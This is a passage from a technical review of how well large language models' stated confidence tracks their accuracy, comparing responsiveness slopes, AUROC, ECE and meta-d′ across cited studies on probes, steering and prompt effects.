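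On MATH it was 0.072, and it persisted among models of similar accuracy. Nearly all of it came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. The distinction may not matter to a user who wants to know whether an answer is right, but it matters to someone who asks for confidence first to avoid paying for a long solution.

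Because this study used a yes-or-no format, it could miss self-knowledge that graded confidence would show. A model that would state 55% on one question and 95% on another may say yes to both.

### A slope of 0.097 across models

Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an undated article on the company's website, plots the average confidence of 19 models on SQuAD against their average performance. The fitted slope is 0.097, with a p-value of 0.5.

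The article almost certainly describes an earlier stage of Moran and Whiting's study, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Moran led both projects, and both used SQuAD without its passages and found a first factor of 55%. The article also mentions plans for further analysis, and the paper adds one model and five benchmarks. The paper plots the same kind of comparison but doesn't report a slope.

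It isn't clear which variable is on which axis, because the article's text and plot caption suggest opposite directions, but this makes little difference here. A p-value of 0.5 with 19 models implies a correlation of about 0.16, so swapping the axes would give a slope of roughly 0.3. The published slope has a standard error of about 0.14, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. The data therefore rule out a slope of 1 but are consistent with a modest positive slope.

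A slope near zero across models is compatible with much higher slopes within them. Suppose model m's confidence is

C = kₘ + s · p,

where kₘ is the model's general tendency to state high or low numbers. The slope across the models' averages is then

s + Cov(kₘ, mean p) / Var(mean p).

Suppose three models have average success rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and each has a slope of 0.5. If their values of kₘ are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, each has an average confidence of 0.8, so the slope across models is 0.

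Real models differ in this general tendency. Pareto AI found Claude models cautious and GPT models eager on SQuAD, and Moran and Whiting found that models inclined to say yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others. A user therefore can't assume that the more confident of two models is more accurate, but each model's confidence may still help show which of its own answers are more likely to be right.

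Pareto AI also reproduced the 19 models' answers with roughly 80% agreement by adjusting a single internal setting in another model, Mistral-7B. This fits the idea that the models share one difficulty scale but have different thresholds. However, the article gives no baseline, and a program that always answered yes would agree 80% of the time with any model that answers yes to 80% of questions.

### Information that stated confidence leaves out

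A model can have a low slope even when its internal state predicts its accuracy well. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a question) of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict its success rate over 50 attempts from its activations. In Qwen, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with success rates grouped into bins, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

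A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This suggests that the model computes its stated confidence largely separately from the accuracy signal, although the two probes' readings could still be related if activations vary together along both directions.

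Miao and Ungar then used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, the probe estimated the chance of success. While the model stated its confidence, they added a vector to its activations to push the stated number towards that estimate, a technique called steering. On the MATH benchmark, steering reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give a range of 3.4- to 10.6-fold.

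ECE can improve when only the average level of confidence changes, and the paper reports no slopes. Its Brier scores, which appear to compare confidence with success rates, give a little evidence about tracking. After steering, they imply a typical gap of 0.15 to 0.19 between confidence and success rate. A model that always stated its average success rate would have a typical gap equal to the standard deviation of the success rates. On a benchmark with both easy and very hard problems, that standard deviation is probably larger than the steered gap. If so, the steered confidence tracked success, with a recalibration slope above 1/2. Each steered confidence figure averages 50 replies, so a figure from a single reply would be less accurate. The method also needs access to the activations and a separate pass for confidence, and Miao and Ungar tested it only on small models.

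Miao and Ungar did not compare the probe with other models' success, so it may be detecting shared difficulty instead of self-knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a related check. Once the analysis included question difficulty, activations from early in a model's reasoning helped little in predicting success across questions. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

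The same question applies to signals from a model's behaviour. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models seven rewordings of each mathematics problem. The more a model's answers disagreed, the more other models tended to fail the problem. Even among problems the model had solved, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.55 on two benchmarks. But a model that solves a problem once may fail it on another attempt, so the disagreement may also reflect the model's own uncertainty.

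Kim and Moon found the clearest evidence that models have information about their own limits that they don't state. They had models answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to their own replies. After removing shared difficulty, they found a mean correlation of 0.26 between these averages and accuracy, compared with 0.12 for the models' stated predictions. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was 0.46 with five questions and 0.78 with all of them, compared with −0.03 for its stated predictions. Other models' probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of about 0, so the signal was specific to each model. Asking for confidence right after each answer recovered little of this signal.

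Training can improve confidence estimates, but they may still reflect the consistency of a model's answers more than their correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for stated confidence before training and 0.73 for a trained probe afterwards. On questions unlike the training data, however, the probe mostly tracked how consistently the model chose the same option, so it gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong answer.

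### How the request changes the level and the slope

Suppose a new prompt adds an amount δ to the confidence on each item. The mean of δ changes the level, and the responsiveness slope changes by

Cov(δ, p) / Var(p).

A shift of the same size on every item does not change the slope, but a larger shift on the items the model usually fails lowers it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed the same answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's message. Across six open models on MMLU, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. The change in apparent source shifted the level of confidence and probably the slope too, because confidence rose most for a group of wrong answers. Confidence in these answers was near zero when they came from the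 user and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Part of this pattern may arise because confidence already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers without saying who wrote them. The models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted form, but only 5.6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer, so wording mattered about twice as much as correctness. If wording varies at random between items, it adds noise to the stated confidence, and this noise lowers only the recalibration slope.

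On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. This raises the level of confidence and lowers the slope, because the extra confidence goes to wrong answers.

Kim and Kang found an even larger effect of context on token probability, the probability that a model assigns to the words of an answer. They kept the answers fixed and replaced a bare question with the prompt that had produced them. The average probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the answers' ranking by probability also changed. This doesn't show that stated confidence would change by as much, because they held it fixed here.

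Solving a problem and rating confidence in the same reply can also interfere with each other. Miao and Ungar compared the internal direction for high confidence with the one for high accuracy. The cosine between them was as high as 0.26, a weak alignment, when the prompt asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues obtained higher slopes by asking for confidence without answers, so a measured slope depends on the prompt as well as the model.

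### How the slope differs from AUROC and meta-d′

AUROC tends to be higher for models that do the task better, which makes it hard to compare self-monitoring across models of different ability. Psychologists developed meta-d′ to deal with this problem. In a two-choice task, d′ measures how well someone tells the two options apart. If the person favours neither option, d′ is twice the standard normal score of their accuracy, so 84% accuracy gives a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's confidence does. The ratio meta-d′/d′, called the M-ratio or metacognitive efficiency, is 1 if the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers.

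Dai and Wang found that Qwen3-30B had the lowest M-ratio, 0.62, when models stated their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Their six models ranked in the same order by AUROC as by M-ratio, and by ECE apart from one tie. However, their formula for d′ also uses confidence on right and wrong answers instead of performance on the task, so their ratios aren't directly comparable with those from experiments on people.

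The measures can disagree. Suppose models J and K each answer equal numbers of easy and hard two-choice questions.

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy / hard | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.60 |
| Stated confidence, easy / hard | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Responsiveness slope | 0.25 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Meta-d′ | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Model J does better on AUROC and meta-d′, while Model K does better on the slope and the M-ratio. If Model J stated 0.75 on the hard questions instead of 0.90, its slope would rise to 1 and the other three measures would stay the same.

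AUROC suits someone who can check only half of the answers. Checking the half with the lowest stated confidence catches 83% of Model J's errors but only 67% of Model K's. Someone who accepts answers above a stated probability needs the recalibration slope and intercept, because the answers to which Model J assigns 0.90 are correct only 75% of the time. The responsiveness slope shows whether a correction for average overconfidence will carry over to harder or easier questions, as it does for Model K but not for Model J. The M-ratio suits a researcher comparing self-monitoring between models of different ability.

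None of these measures is enough for deciding which kinds of work to pass to a stronger system. Kim and Moon scored the order in which kinds of work would be passed on, from 0 for a random order to 1 for the best order. Orders based on open models' own predictions scored 0.02, while those based on the average accuracy of other models scored 0.84.

### Does the slope only reflect the mix of items?

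A different set of questions would often give a different slope, but the other measures have the same weakness. For example, a model that always states its exact success rate has an AUROC of 0.80 on equal numbers of items with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, but only 0.60 if those rates are 0.4 and 0.6. Its responsiveness slope is 1 in both cases. The M-ratio also depends on the questions. If Model K's success rates were 0.75 and 0.55 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, and it still stated higher confidence on the easy questions, its M-ratio would rise from 0.95 to 1.20.

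The responsiveness slope stays the same across mixes of items only if confidence follows the same straight line everywhere. Reliable errors like those Yax and colleagues found break this condition. Suppose a model states 0.9 on items it always gets right, 0.5 on items it gets right half the time, and 0.9 on items it always gets wrong. With equal numbers of each, its slope is 0, but removing the items it always gets wrong raises the slope to 0.8.

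Users should therefore estimate the slope on questions like their own, or weight the test questions to match. A test of very easy and nearly impossible questions can produce a high slope from shared difficulty alone, so researchers who want to learn whether a model knows its own limits should include questions on which models of similar ability differ.

Separate slopes for each subject would also help, but estimating them takes many questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in 33 models on MMLU. Across the models, the separation was clearest on applied professional knowledge and weakest on formal reasoning and natural science. The study had too few questions to profile individual models reliably.
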